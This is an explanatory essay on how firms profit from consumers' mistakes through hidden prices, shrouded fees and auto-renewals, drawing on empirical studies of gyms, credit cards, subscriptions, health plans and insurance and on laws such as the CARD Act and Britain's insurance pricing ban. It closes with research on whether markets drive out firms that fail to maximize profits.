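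*Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer* proves that, for most of the kinds of weighting researchers use, even very mild weighting lets a seller design a bet that attracts a buyer but gives the buyer an average loss as large as the seller likes.

This result differs from Laibson and Yariv's because they assume that a consumer values each extra unit less than the last, so at any given prices she eventually stops trading. Azevedo and Gottlieb's buyer never stops, because for any gamble, some other gamble would make both her and the firm better off. As a result, neither a monopoly nor a competitive market reaches an equilibrium, so Laibson and Yariv's theorem about competitive equilibrium doesn't apply to her.

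Unlimited profit requires a buyer with unlimited money. *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (2024) addresses the same problem for people who like risk. Without a limit, they would keep raising their stakes forever. The paper rejects this as impossible in practice and caps the stakes at everything the market contains. With a cap like that, markets can reach an equilibrium again, though an individual buyer may still lose everything she has.

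So a seller can run a money pump only if he has power over the victim, as the lone dealer and the apple farmer do, or if no rival can profit by correcting the victim's mistake. A competitor can offer the gambler better odds, which may shrink the seller's margin, but he earns nothing by persuading her not to gamble. A speculator also gains nothing by telling a newcomer that the asset is worthless, because the newcomer then won't buy it from anyone. Hidden prices can survive competition for much the same reason.

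## How do firms profit from customers' mistakes?

Printer ink is a standard example of a hidden price. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, report that over the life of an ink-jet printer, the cartridges cost ten times as much as the printer, and that only 3% of owners say they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

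Competition can keep printer companies from getting rich this way. If every new customer will later spend hundreds of dollars on ink, every company wants more customers, and the easiest way to win them is to cut the price of the printer. Customers' losses therefore depend on how much of the hidden profit on ink they get back through cheaper printers.

### How competition can return the money

Heidhues and Kőszegi work this out for two firms that sell similar products. Each unit costs a firm c to supply. Customers differ in which firm they prefer, and the most loyal would pay up to t dollars extra to buy from their favourite. Each firm sets a visible price f and a hidden price a, which cannot go above some maximum. All the customers are naive and compare only the visible prices, so raising the hidden price loses a firm no sales, and both firms set it at the maximum.

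They then compete on the visible price. If tastes are spread evenly, a firm that undercuts its rival by a dollar wins an extra 1/(2t) of all customers. It also earns a dollar less on each customer it already has, which at equal prices is half of them. Each customer is worth f + a − c, so a small cut pays if (f + a − c)/(2t) is more than one half, and a small rise pays if it is less. Prices settle where neither pays, at

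f = c + t − a.

Every dollar of hidden price takes a dollar off the visible one.

Suppose c is $10, t is $2 and a is $5. The visible price is then $7, and customers pay $12 in all. With 100 customers, each of the two firms serves 50 and makes $2 on each, or $100. A firm that cut its price by 40 cents would make $1.60 on each of 60 customers, or $96, and one that raised its price by 40 cents would make $2.40 on each of 40, also $96. If customers understood the hidden price, they would compare totals, and competition would bring the total to c + t, which is again $12, so their naivety costs them nothing.

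The result requires more than one seller. If only one firm sells a product worth $20 to everybody, that firm can charge a visible $20 and a hidden $5, leaving each customer $5 worse off than if she had bought nothing.

It also protects only people who would have bought the product anyway. Suppose the product costs $10 to make and is worth $8 to customers. They see a price of $7, buy it and end up paying $12. Someone who understood the full price would not have bought it.

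Finally, customers must notice some part of the price in full, so that firms can compete on it. If customers notice only 80 cents of every dollar they will pay, each price cut wins fewer of them, as if they were more attached to their favourite firm. In the example, this raises the firms' profit on each sale from $2 to $2.50.

### When the visible price can fall no further

If the hidden price is $15 instead of $5, the formula gives a visible price of minus $3, so the firms would have to pay people to take the product. If the visible price can't go below zero, customers pay $15 instead of $12, and the firms make $5 per customer instead of $2. Both firms would like to attract more customers at that profit, but they can't cut the visible price any further.

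Firms have several reasons not to pay people to become customers. A credit-card company that paid people to sign up would attract some who took the money and went on using another card. American mutual funds can't pay new investors to join, because a 1940 law forbids favouring them over existing ones. Customers may also suspect a catch. Heidhues and Kőszegi sketch a version of the model in which customers take a very low price as a sign of hidden charges and refuse to buy, so firms stop cutting prices and keep the profit, and customers pay more than they would if they were more trusting.

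### Why rivals keep quiet

A firm could tell everyone about the hidden charge and offer a lower total price. In the $12 example it would gain nothing, because customers already pay what they would pay if they understood the charge. When the visible price is stuck at zero, whether it would gain depends on what the product is worth.

Suppose the product is worth $20, and one firm explains the charge and cuts its total price from $15 to $14. It now makes $4 on each of 75 customers, or $300, up from $250. Its rival has to respond, and the total price falls towards $12.

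Now suppose the product is worth only $12. Customers who learn that it costs $15 in total will stop buying it unless the total price drops to $12 or less. Even if a firm that revealed the charge won all 100 customers, it would make only $2 on each, or $200. So the firm keeps quiet, and people go on paying $15 for something worth $12. A hidden charge is therefore least likely to be exposed when customers would be better off not buying the product at all.

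*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) argues that more competition helps if the product is worth more than it costs to make. With three firms, each would make about $167 by keeping quiet, so one might prefer to explain the charge and take up to $200. But if the product is worth less than it costs to make, no firm can gain by explaining, however many firms there are. A good alternative can also discourage firms from explaining. A fund manager who explains how fees eat into returns sends the investor to a cheap index fund, which earns little for any firm.

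Gabaix and Laibson found another reason firms stay silent about a charge, which applies when customers can avoid it once they know about it. In their example, it costs Hilton $100 to supply a hotel room. Hilton charges $80 and makes another $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which cost it nothing to provide. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with the extras included, and its advertisements warn customers about Hilton's charges. Customers who see them learn to bring a mobile phone and eat elsewhere, an inconvenience equivalent to paying $10. A night at Hilton now costs them $90 in all, so they stay there. Transparent has paid for advertising that makes Hilton's customers better off but doesn't win any of them.

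They call this the curse of debiasing. It wouldn't arise if all customers assumed that any price a firm hides is high. Firms with reasonable charges would then publish them to avoid suspicion, which would make the remaining firms look worse, until every firm had published its prices.

These arguments assume that one firm can make all customers aware of their mistakes. If one firm can instead confuse all customers, for example by splitting its price into many parts, competition can make things worse. Firms with loyal customers earn a good margin without confusing anyone, but firms whose margins have been competed away almost entirely can restore them by making prices harder to understand. Heidhues and Kőszegi know of no research on which assumption is closer to the truth.

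Well-meaning firms can't do much to protect naive customers. A bank that wanted only to do its best for its customers, but had to break even, would need to charge openly for accounts that its rivals seem to give away, and naive customers would go to the rivals. The rivals don't need any theory of psychology, since they could arrive at the same prices by trying different ones and keeping the most profitable.

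### Who pays for whom

Now suppose that only half the customers are naive. The other half are sophisticated, meaning that they foresee the hidden charge and can avoid it at no cost. Firms then collect the $5 charge from only half their customers, or $2.50 per customer on average, so competition lowers the visible price by only $2.50. In general, if a share α of customers is naive, the visible price is c + t − αa, which here is $9.50. Sophisticated customers pay only that, while naive ones pay $14.50. If all customers were naive, each would pay $12 in total.

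Firms make the same profit as before, and naive customers in effect subsidise sophisticated ones. Firms would rather not serve the sophisticated customers, but anything that drives them away, such as a higher visible price, also drives away naive ones.

British banks typically charge nothing for an account but a lot for overdrafts. The minority of customers who pay these fees, often several times, have markedly lower incomes than the rest. Heidhues and Kőszegi quote a judge who called this business model a "reverse Robin Hood exercise".

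Some people fit neither group because they know about the fees and know they won't manage to avoid them. *Behavioral Consumers in Industrial Organization* (Grubb, 2015) describes a theory of why they might prefer a credit union, a lender owned by its customers, even if its visible prices are higher. A credit union has less to gain from customers' mistakes, so these people can trust it to keep its hidden fees low.

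### Sorting customers by naivety

A firm can profit even more if it can tell which customers are naive. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) compares a bank that learns about its customers' tastes with one that learns about their mistakes.

In their example, the bank has no competitors, and everyone values an account without overdrafts at $3. If the bank charges p dollars for every dollar overdrawn, customers overdraw by 2 − p dollars. (The amounts are unrealistic but keep the arithmetic simple.) Suppose that a quarter of the customers are heavy users, who overdraw by $2 more than the others at any fee. If the bank can't tell who they are, it earns the most by charging 50 cents per dollar overdrawn and about $4.13 for the account.

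Suppose the heavy users overdraw because they find it useful. If the bank learns who they are, it stops charging for overdrafts and instead charges the heavy users $11 for the account and everyone else $5. The heavy users no longer get a bargain, but no fee stops anyone from making a useful overdraft.

If the heavy users overdraw by mistake, for example because they mistime their bills, the extra overdrafts are worth nothing to them. They also don't expect these overdrafts, so they won't pay more for an account than anyone else. Once the bank knows who they are, it can profit only by raising their overdraft fee. It charges them $3 for the account and $2 per dollar overdrawn, and each overdraws by $2 and pays $4 in fees. This leaves each of them $4 worse off than with no account, compared with $1 before the bank could identify them.

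Competition does not remove firms' incentive to collect information about which customers are naive. The economist Johannes Johnen concluded that firms can profit from this information even when their products are identical. Suppose that the product costs every firm $10, that half the customers are naive, and that only naive customers pay a hidden price of $5. A firm that can't tell customers apart must charge a visible price of at least $7.50 to break even. A firm that knows from its records who is naive can match that price for naive customers only and collect $12.50 from each.

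There is some evidence that lenders target less sophisticated customers, though Heidhues and Kőszegi do not regard it as conclusive. Credit-card companies in the United States send less educated people offers with low introductory interest rates and high late fees. They also seem to let customers sort themselves by their choice of card. Cards that offer air miles, which appeal mainly to sophisticated customers, tend to charge more up front and less later. Other researchers found that lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated groups.

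### Are these customers incoherent?

Exploitation can push choosers, including AI systems, towards coherence only if someone profits from incoherence itself. The naive customers in the hidden-price model are coherent. They behave exactly like people who are certain that the hidden price is zero and make the best choice given that belief.

Economists usually sort mistakes in other ways. DellaVigna's *Psychology and Economics* (2009) divides departures from the standard model of choice into non-standard preferences, such as self-control problems; non-standard beliefs, such as overconfidence; and non-standard decision making, such as limited attention. These groups don't separate incoherent choosers from coherent ones, because his non-standard preferences include caring about other people, which breaks no axiom of coherent choice.

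#### Gyms and credit cards

In *Paying not to go to the gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, which comes to more than $16 a visit. The usual explanation, according to Grubb, is that people are too optimistic about their self-control, so they overestimate how much they will get for their money. This has much the same effect as underestimating the price. But someone who knows she is lazy might also choose a flat fee, because it makes each extra visit free.

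The gym member's tastes change, like those of the people in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, and changing tastes are not clearly incoherent. A firm can earn a hidden profit from her only if she fails to foresee the change. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model of credit, for example, people multiply all future costs by the same fraction, β. Suppose a borrower's β is 0.80, but she believes it is 0.81. She owes $1,000, which she can repay now or later with 24% interest. She expects that paying $1,240 later will feel like paying $1,004 now, so she plans to repay at once. When the day comes, it feels like $992, so she puts off repaying.

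An error of 0.01 in her forecast has cost her $240. Lenders in this model also lend more than is good for the borrower, because the unexpected interest grows with the loan. If she had been just as impatient but had known that her β was 0.80, she would have counted the $240 as part of the price, and a rival with a lower rate could have won her business.

Firms can also make this kind of profit when customers' tastes don't change. In 2008 the economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler showed that a monopolist would offer much the same contracts to customers who have no self-control problem but are unsure what they will want later, if some of them misjudge how likely they are to want each option.

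#### Phone plans

Phone companies can profit from customers who correctly estimate their average usage but underestimate how much it varies. Suppose a woman believes she will use 100 minutes every month, when in fact she uses 50 minutes in half of the months and 150 in the other half. At 30 cents a minute, her bill would average $30. A company instead offers her 100 minutes for $30, with extra minutes at 40 cents each. She expects to pay $30 on either plan, but on the second she pays $50 in half of the months, so her bill averages $40. Grubb found that this mistake explained customers' choices of plan and the minutes they used better than the obvious alternatives did.

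Her forecast is false, but it is coherent because it gives a probability of 100% to one outcome and zero to all others.

#### Overdrafts, renewals and taxes

Inattention is harder to classify, because a coherent person could also misjudge how attentive he will be. He might pick a bank account because he wrongly expects always to watch his balance, or take a cheap first year of a subscription because he wrongly expects to remember to cancel before it renews at a higher price.

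Some customers, though, seem to know about a charge and still ignore it. American shops include the excise tax on alcohol in the shelf price but add the sales tax at the till. The economist Raj Chetty and his colleagues found that people's purchases responded much more to the excise tax. Someone who understands both taxes and still responds more to a dollar of one than to a dollar of the other is incoherent, like the warranty buyer swayed by how the price is quoted. But a shopper who had forgotten the sales tax, or thought the shop didn't charge it on alcohol, would behave the same way.

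Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest a test that regulators could use to detect mistakes. If a printer buyer will need 40 cartridges, a $1 rise in the price of a cartridge should put her off as much as a $40 rise in the price of the printer. If it puts her off less, she is making a mistake. She may have forecast that she would need only ten cartridges, or known she would need 40 and ignored their cost. The test gives the same result in both cases.

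#### Clearer cases

Loss aversion, which is part of prospect theory, is a better example of real incoherence. If people judge gains and losses against what they expected, they can value the same coat differently on two days when only their expectations have changed. This doesn't fit expected utility theory, which assigns one value to each outcome. A shop can take advantage by selling the coat cheaply on some days and at full price on others. The chance of a bargain leads customers to expect to own the coat, so they will pay extra to avoid the loss they would feel going home without it. This can happen even if they forecast everything correctly, including their own disappointment.

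Some people also choose health plans and electricity suppliers that are worse than another option in every way that matters. Grubb points out that giving too much weight to one part of the price can't explain this, because the other option is better on every part. Many of these people probably find the comparison confusing or stay with an old choice out of habit, so they may not know what the alternatives are.

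Firms also profit from customers' confusion. Confused customers each make different mistakes, like the buyers in Laibson's lecture who misjudge identical products at random, so firms can raise the whole price without hiding any of it. Overconfident customers, by contrast, tend to make the same false forecast, so firms hide charges where those customers won't look, and competition may still return the money to customers through lower visible prices.

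## How much do customers lose by such mistakes, and what protects them?

In the hidden-price model, customers' losses depend on how much of the hidden charge competition returns to them. To measure real losses, economists need records of what people paid and what they used, and they have obtained these from gyms, employers, banks and a payment-card network.

### What the records show

The gym members whom DellaVigna and Malmendier followed could buy a ten-visit pass for $100 instead of a membership. Of those who took the monthly contract without an employer's subsidy, 80% would have saved money by paying per visit. On average, they could have saved about $600 of the roughly $1,400 they spent on membership, or more than 40%. But only 14% of the sample paid full price. Many of the others paid less because their employers covered part of the fee.

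Much of the loss came from overestimating future visits. Gym users predicted that they would go 9.5 times a month, more than twice as often as members actually went. Members on the monthly contract, which renews automatically, also took an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit to cancel. At the typical full-price fee of $79 a month, that delay cost them about $180. People pay more for a monthly contract so that they can leave at any time, yet those who chose it were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had signed up for a whole year.

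Other gym users make the same forecasting error. *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*, in Quartz, describes an experiment with 836 new members, who expected on average to go three times a week. After eight weeks they were going once a week. Some could earn a gift card worth $30 or $60 by going nine times in six weeks, but the offer made no significant difference.

Employees sometimes choose health plans that leave them worse off whatever happens. Suppose two plans differ only in price and in the deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to pay. One plan costs $600 a year more, and its deductible is $500 lower. Someone who picks it loses $600 if she stays healthy and $100 if she falls seriously ill. A 2017 study by Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor covered 23,894 employees of an American firm that offered many such plans. Most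 chose one that was worse in this way, which cost them the equivalent of 24% of their premiums.

No belief about one's own health can justify such a choice, but the employees' preferences may still have been consistent. The researchers also ran experiments with hypothetical plans and traced the mistake mainly to a crude comparison of costs, so the employees had probably misjudged the prices.

Many other firms offer menus like this. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, estimate that at about half of the firms that offer both a high and a low deductible, the high-deductible plan is the better buy across a wide range of medical bills, typically saving more than $500 a year. Employers may be passing on the difference in what the plans cost them, rather than trying to catch people out. If people who expect large bills prefer a low deductible, that plan will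 cost more per member, and the extra premium can exceed the most that the lower deductible could save.

Subscribers who want a service are hard to tell from those who have forgotten about it. To separate them, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, looked at what happens when a bank replaces a customer's card. The subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details to keep the service, and so has to decide whether to keep it. In all ten large American services they studied, including entertainment, security and newspapers, far more people cancelled in the month when their card changed than in other months.

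They then estimated how soon people would have cancelled if they had reconsidered every month. On average, a subscriber had an 18% chance of thinking about a subscription in a given month. At that rate, someone who no longer wants a $10 service will typically make four or five more payments before she notices. This inattention raised sellers' revenue by 87% on average, from 14% for one service to more than 200% for another. In a second model, where people notice the charge but find cancelling a nuisance, the average increase was 120%. In both models, about half of what subscribers paid was for months they would not otherwise have bought.

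These figures cover only people who signed up. In a field experiment with a European newspaper, fewer people signed up when the subscription would renew automatically, so some customers foresee their own inertia and stay away. In a *Discussion* of the card study for the Federal Trade Commission, the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain, who helped run that experiment, agreed that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers. But he thought it unclear how bad this is without knowing why they don't cancel. Someone who knowingly pays $10 to put off a tedious phone call has lost less than someone who forgot to cancel.

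Forgetting also costs people money on store cards, which are credit cards that work at only one retailer or a small group of them. Robinson, Russel and Shi (2025), in *Behavioral Cross-Selling*, used credit records for one million Americans. Store cards held 17% of the card debt in these records but accounted for 45% of missed minimum payments, which trigger late fees. People pay about $65 in late fees for every $1,000 they spend on clothing-store cards. Among people with two or more cards, nearly half of the missed store-card payments were avoidable, because the same person had paid enough above the minimum on another card that month to cover the missed payment.

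### Do rival sellers return the money?

If competition returns hidden charges to customers through lower visible prices, a law that cuts a hidden charge should raise other prices by about the same amount. The American CARD Act of 2009 provides a test, because it limited late fees on credit cards and banned fees for exceeding the credit limit unless the customer had agreed to them beforehand. The law did not cover small-business cards, which the same banks issue in much the same way. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues compared the two kinds of card across 160 million accounts.

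Fees fell by $22.58 per account per year, or 1.6% of the average amount borrowed. For people with credit scores below 660, the drop was $57.69, or 5.3%. If the same was true of all American card debt, customers saved $11.9 billion a year. Interest charges did not rise to make up for this, and banks did not lend less.

Under perfect competition, banks would have had to recover all of the lost fees in other ways. The best estimate is that they recovered none, though the data cannot rule out a recovery of as much as 61%. Competition between card issuers had therefore probably let banks keep much of this money. The data cover only about two years after the law took effect, so they can't show whether some banks later left the market or raised their prices.

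Banks recovered more of their lost revenue when Congress capped the fees they earn on debit-card purchases. They made up about 30% of it, according to other research that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

Competition doesn't necessarily eliminate contracts that profit from customers' mistakes. In 2001 the United States had nearly 17,000 health clubs, and few of its industries were less concentrated. DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed 97 clubs in the Boston area and found that 87 offered a monthly contract that renewed automatically. Competition may have made those contracts cheaper, but it did not replace them with contracts that expire.

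In British insurance, competition for new customers helped to create the hidden charge. Home and motor insurers sold first-year policies cheaply, which benefited customers who switched every year, and raised the price at each renewal. Most used complex methods to identify the customers least likely to switch. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, estimated that about six million customers were paying more than the average price for their risk, according to Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*. They could have saved about £1.2 billion a year in total, or £200 each.

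Store cards show a similar pattern. Robinson and colleagues found that retailers with more forgetful customers are more likely to offer a card and, when they do, tend to give larger sign-up discounts. Some of the late fees therefore go back to customers, though not only to those who paid them. Retailers also have an advantage over other lenders because the customer is already in the shop. At Macy's, Nordstrom and Kohl's, average credit card revenue from 2022 to 2024 exceeded operating income.

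Bennett (2022), in *Integrating Consumer Behaviour Insights in Competition Enforcement*, a background note for the OECD, concludes that more competition usually helps consumers, but may not remove the distortions their mistakes cause and can sometimes make consumers worse off. None of the studies above compares the same market with few sellers and with many, so they are only indirect evidence of how adding a seller affects hidden charges.

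### How fast do people learn?

In the laboratory, most people learned to avoid a money pump within a few rounds. Cardholders take longer to learn to avoid fees, and they seem to forget what they have learned. *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2013) used three years of monthly statements from 128,000 American accounts. New cardholders paid about $14 a month in fees for late payments, cash advances and going over their limit, and these fees fell by about 75% over the first four years of an account. The share of accounts paying a late fee in a given month fell from about 27% for new accounts to 19% after a year and 7% after four years.

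Cardholders seemed to learn from paying fees. Those who had paid a late fee the month before were 40% less likely than average to pay one in the current month. They were also especially likely to pay their next bill more than two weeks early. But the effect faded by 10% to 20% a month, so half of it was gone within three to seven months. People with higher incomes learned about twice as fast as those with lower incomes, and forgot more slowly. The researchers could not observe what cardholders knew or were thinking about, and they describe their findings as suggestive correlations.

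*How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) suggests a simpler explanation, based on about 243,000 British cards opened in 2013 and 2014. Late fees fell there too, but only because some people set up automatic payments after being charged. Those who kept paying by hand still had about a 20% chance of a late fee each month, even though they had enough money to pay. At £12 per fee, the legal maximum, this would cost about £29 a year.

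Automatic payment was free and nearly always worked, but people who adopted it tended to live in richer and better-educated areas. Someone who sets it to pay only the minimum avoids late fees, but may stop looking at the bill, repay the debt more slowly and so pay more interest.

People probably learn more easily when they can see the loss clearly. A late fee is a separate item on a statement, and British card companies also write to customers about it. A forgotten subscription appears as the same small charge every month. An employee in a poor health plan never sees what she would have paid under a better one, and most employees in poor plans in the 2017 study did not switch to a better plan the following year.

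### What have laws achieved?

The CARD Act's limits on fees saved customers far more than its disclosure rule, which required card statements to show what a customer would have to pay each month to clear the debt in three years. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of accounts paying at that rate rose by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. They estimate that the rule saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, about one two-hundredth of what the fee limits saved. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that customers don't necessarily understand a price just because the seller has disclosed it. For example, investors often fail to grasp mutual funds' management fees, even though the law already requires funds to publish them.

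Britain banned the loyalty penalty in insurance outright. Since January 2022, home and motor insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than an equivalent new customer would pay. The FCA's own economists assessed the result in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). They compared the average prices that renewing and new customers paid:

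| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Home insurance | Renewing customers paid £95.38 more | Renewing customers paid £49.17 more |
| Motor insurance | Renewing customers paid £20.76 less | Renewing customers paid £109.19 less |

Renewing motorists are safer on average than new customers, so they should pay less. The remaining gap in home insurance does not necessarily mean that insurers are breaking the rule. When the FCA looked into individual firms with suspicious patterns, it generally found technical errors or an acceptable explanation.

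The ban did less to lower prices overall. After allowing for inflation and other influences, Chan and colleagues estimate that it cut motor premiums by an average of £6.63 a policy, a little over 1% of the typical price. Over ten years this would save motorists about £1.6 billion, though the figure could be anywhere from £163 million to £3 billion. The FCA had predicted £2.5 billion. Chan and colleagues found no clear effect on home insurance prices.

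The ban seems to have moved money between customers more than it took money from insurers. New motor customers paid £111 more on average after the ban, partly because of inflation, while existing customers paid only £23 more. People who used to switch every year for a cheap deal lost some of their advantage, though they may also have saved time, which the estimate leaves out.

In the United States, attempts to make subscriptions easier to cancel have mostly stalled. The Federal Trade Commission finished a "click to cancel" rule in October 2024, but an appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025, just before it would have taken effect (Public Citizen, *FTC restarts rulemaking on subscription practices*). The commission's 1973 rule still applies, but only to plans in which a seller regularly ships goods and bills customers who don't refuse them (Steptoe, *FTC Reopens Negative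 Option Marketing Rulemaking*, 2026).

In March 2026 the commission asked for public comments on a new rule. The law firm BCLP, in *I'm Not Dead Yet* (2026), says this begins a process that will take years. Meanwhile the commission sues individual companies under an existing law on online sales, as it did Uber in 2025. New York City's own rule, in force since October 1, 2026, requires that a subscription be as easy to cancel as it was to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

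Easier cancellation may not help much if the main problem is that people forget. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more than the hassle of cancelling, though their data can't separate the two. In their simulation, a stricter rule that made people choose every six months whether to keep a subscription would remove 45% to 48% of the extra revenue that sellers earn from inertia. The simulation leaves out any changes in sellers' prices or in who signs up.

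### Can these losses ruin people?

In nearly all of these cases, the contract limits what a customer can lose. A gym member can't lose more than the membership fee, and a cardholder who forgets one payment owes a late fee of £12 or $30. Most of these customers stay. Robinson and colleagues found that people who missed a payment on a store card were about as likely to use the card afterwards as before. So firms can collect small sums from the same millions of people for years.

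Poorer people bear more of the cost. The limits on fees saved American cardholders with low credit scores more than seven times as much per account as other cardholders, because those with low scores had been paying much more. In the health-plan study, low-income employees were more likely to choose a plan that was worse in every case.

After a first late payment, the interest rate on British credit cards rose by an average of about two percentage points, from about 6%. Cardholders could also lose an interest-free offer or part of their credit limit, and could find it harder to borrow elsewhere.

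Payday loans are an exception to the pattern of bounded losses. The economists Paige Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman compared first-time applicants who narrowly passed a lender's credit check with others who narrowly failed. Those who got a loan were more likely to go bankrupt within two years, although a typical loan was only about $300. Many had borrowed repeatedly at high interest. Most were already in financial trouble when they first applied, so a small extra burden could be enough to bankrupt them. Some may have underestimated how often they would need to borrow, while others may have understood the risk and needed the money anyway.

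## Do markets drive out badly run firms?

Unlike a careless shopper, a badly run firm has no salary to cover its losses, so markets should drive it out more easily. Since about 1950, economists have used this idea to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits.

### The argument from natural selection

Alchian (1950) argues in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists can predict what will happen to an industry even if managers can't set out to maximize profits without knowing how their decisions will turn out. This is because firms that happen to make a profit stay and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

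He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving later, though none of them chose wisely. The same reasoning applies to businesses. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says he won't change the size of his staff. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The industry ends up using less labour, as if its managers had responded to the higher wages.

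In Alchian's account, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors to survive, even if none of them is very good. It may also survive by luck. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair stopping when the two players are level again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company that has lasted a century may have survived by similar luck.

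*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) recounts stronger conclusions that other economists drew. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that when firms compete actively, only those that come close to the best possible decisions, by luck or skill, will earn enough to stay. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms behave as if they were maximizing profits, because a firm that doesn't will lose resources and survive only if outsiders keep supplying more.

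A firm that runs at a loss spends the earnings it kept from better years, and investors who see the losses refuse to replace the money. The firm shrinks or closes, while more profitable rivals reinvest and take over its customers. Alchian adds that managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a standard markup, and that someone who copies badly may stumble on an improvement. But he doubts that trial and error will lead a firm to the best decisions, because reaching them may first require changes that make the firm worse off.

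### When the best-run firms don't win

Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if economists believe in profit maximization because of natural selection, they should put selection itself into their theories. Selection may lead to profit maximization only in some circumstances.

*Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter, 1971) models how firms innovate, grow and die. In a later model by Winter and Richard Nelson, firms that maximize profits reinvest the most and eventually dominate. But prices in that model never change and every firm can use the same technology, so the same way of running a firm is always best. Nelson and Winter warned that in a real market the most profitable way to run a firm may depend on conditions.

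The main model in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) lets prices change and allows firms to grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return by maximizing profits, it drives the other out. But as firms with one technology grow, they produce more and the price of their product falls, until a different technology becomes more profitable. If prices react strongly enough, capital can move back and forth between technologies forever. Even with only profit maximizers left, the economy can produce less than it could from the same inputs.

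The owner's patience also matters in this model. Suppose a woman's firm returns 10% a year, but she gives next year's satisfaction only 90% of the weight of this year's. A man's firm returns 6%, but he gives next year's satisfaction 95%. Multiplying growth by patience gives 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 for her and 1.06 × 0.95 = 1.007 for him. If these returns lasted, his firm would drive hers out, even though hers is better run, because he reinvests money that she would spend.

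Outside investors don't necessarily make Friedman's argument work. If they could all foresee how profitable each firm would be, nobody would fund a bad one, so there would be no bad firms for the market to drive out. If some investors are wrong, the bad firms they fund last as long as those investors have money, and Blume and Easley give examples in which the mistaken investors get richer.

#### Why a profit maximizer can be sure to fail

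Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reach the starker result that profit-maximizing firms with uncertain earnings eventually fail. They define a profit maximizer as an owner who maximizes the expected value of all the firm's future dividends, counting later dividends for less. This owner builds up a reserve only to the level where another dollar kept in the business would add less than a dollar to its value, and takes out anything beyond that. Sooner or later, a run of losses uses up the reserve.

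Suppose a firm is equally likely to earn $5 million or lose $1 million each year, and its owner keeps a reserve of at most $5 million. One profitable year refills the reserve, so the firm fails only after five losing years in a row. This takes 62 years on average and has about an 81% chance of happening within a century.

Now suppose a more cautious owner has the same business and the same $5 million. She takes out $1 million every year, good or bad, and leaves the rest. Her reserve grows by $1 million a year on average and has about a 76% chance of never running out.

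If the same mix of new firms starts up every year, the number of cautious firms that will never fail keeps growing. The number of profit maximizers levels off because the old ones keep failing, so they eventually become a negligible share of all firms.

Investors would earn more from a profit maximizer, but they may still back the cautious owner. If her business could return 15% and they can get only 10% elsewhere, she can pay them 10% and otherwise run it as she likes. Only firms that can barely attract investors have to maximize profits. Dutta and Radner find that Friedman's argument holds in only one case, when anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit.

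In Dutta and Radner's model, firms compete for investors but not for customers, so the old cautious firms never push down prices or squeeze out newcomers. The model also leaves out takeovers. A company whose cash keeps growing would be a tempting target, and Dutta and Radner accept that the threat might make its owner less cautious.

Maximizing profits can also be a poor way to survive in a market with only a few firms. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with the power to affect prices may survive better by giving up some profit to reduce its rivals' profits by more. Suppose two firms each make $10 million, and one raises its output so much that the lower price cuts its own profit to $9 million and its rival's to $6 million. It now earns $3 million more than its rival, which makes it the stronger firm.

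### Which firms close, and how fast?

Studies of factories confirm that weak producers are more likely to close, but a factory can be weak in several ways. Earlier researchers had measured productivity by revenue, which combines how much a producer makes with what it charges. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, by Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, looked at industries that had separate records of each.

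Suppose two bakeries have the same staff and ovens. One makes 120 loaves and sells them for $2 each. The other makes only 100 but sells them for $2.50 because it is on a busier street. The second bakery is less efficient, but it takes in $250 to the first's $240, so it may last longer. Foster and colleagues found that efficiency and demand both help a producer survive. Earlier work had underestimated both effects, because efficient producers tend to charge less.

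*Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, by Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues, finds that a Colombian factory's productivity, the demand for its products, its markup and its input costs all helped to explain whether it closed. These factors mattered more when lower tariffs exposed factories to more foreign competition.

Competition between neighbours seems to have a similar effect. *Market Structure and Productivity* examines American plants that make ready-mixed concrete. Where plants are close together, customers can switch easily, so inefficient plants struggle to make a profit. These areas have fewer very inefficient plants and smaller differences in productivity. Nearby rivals could also produce this pattern by making managers work harder, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that inefficient plants closed.

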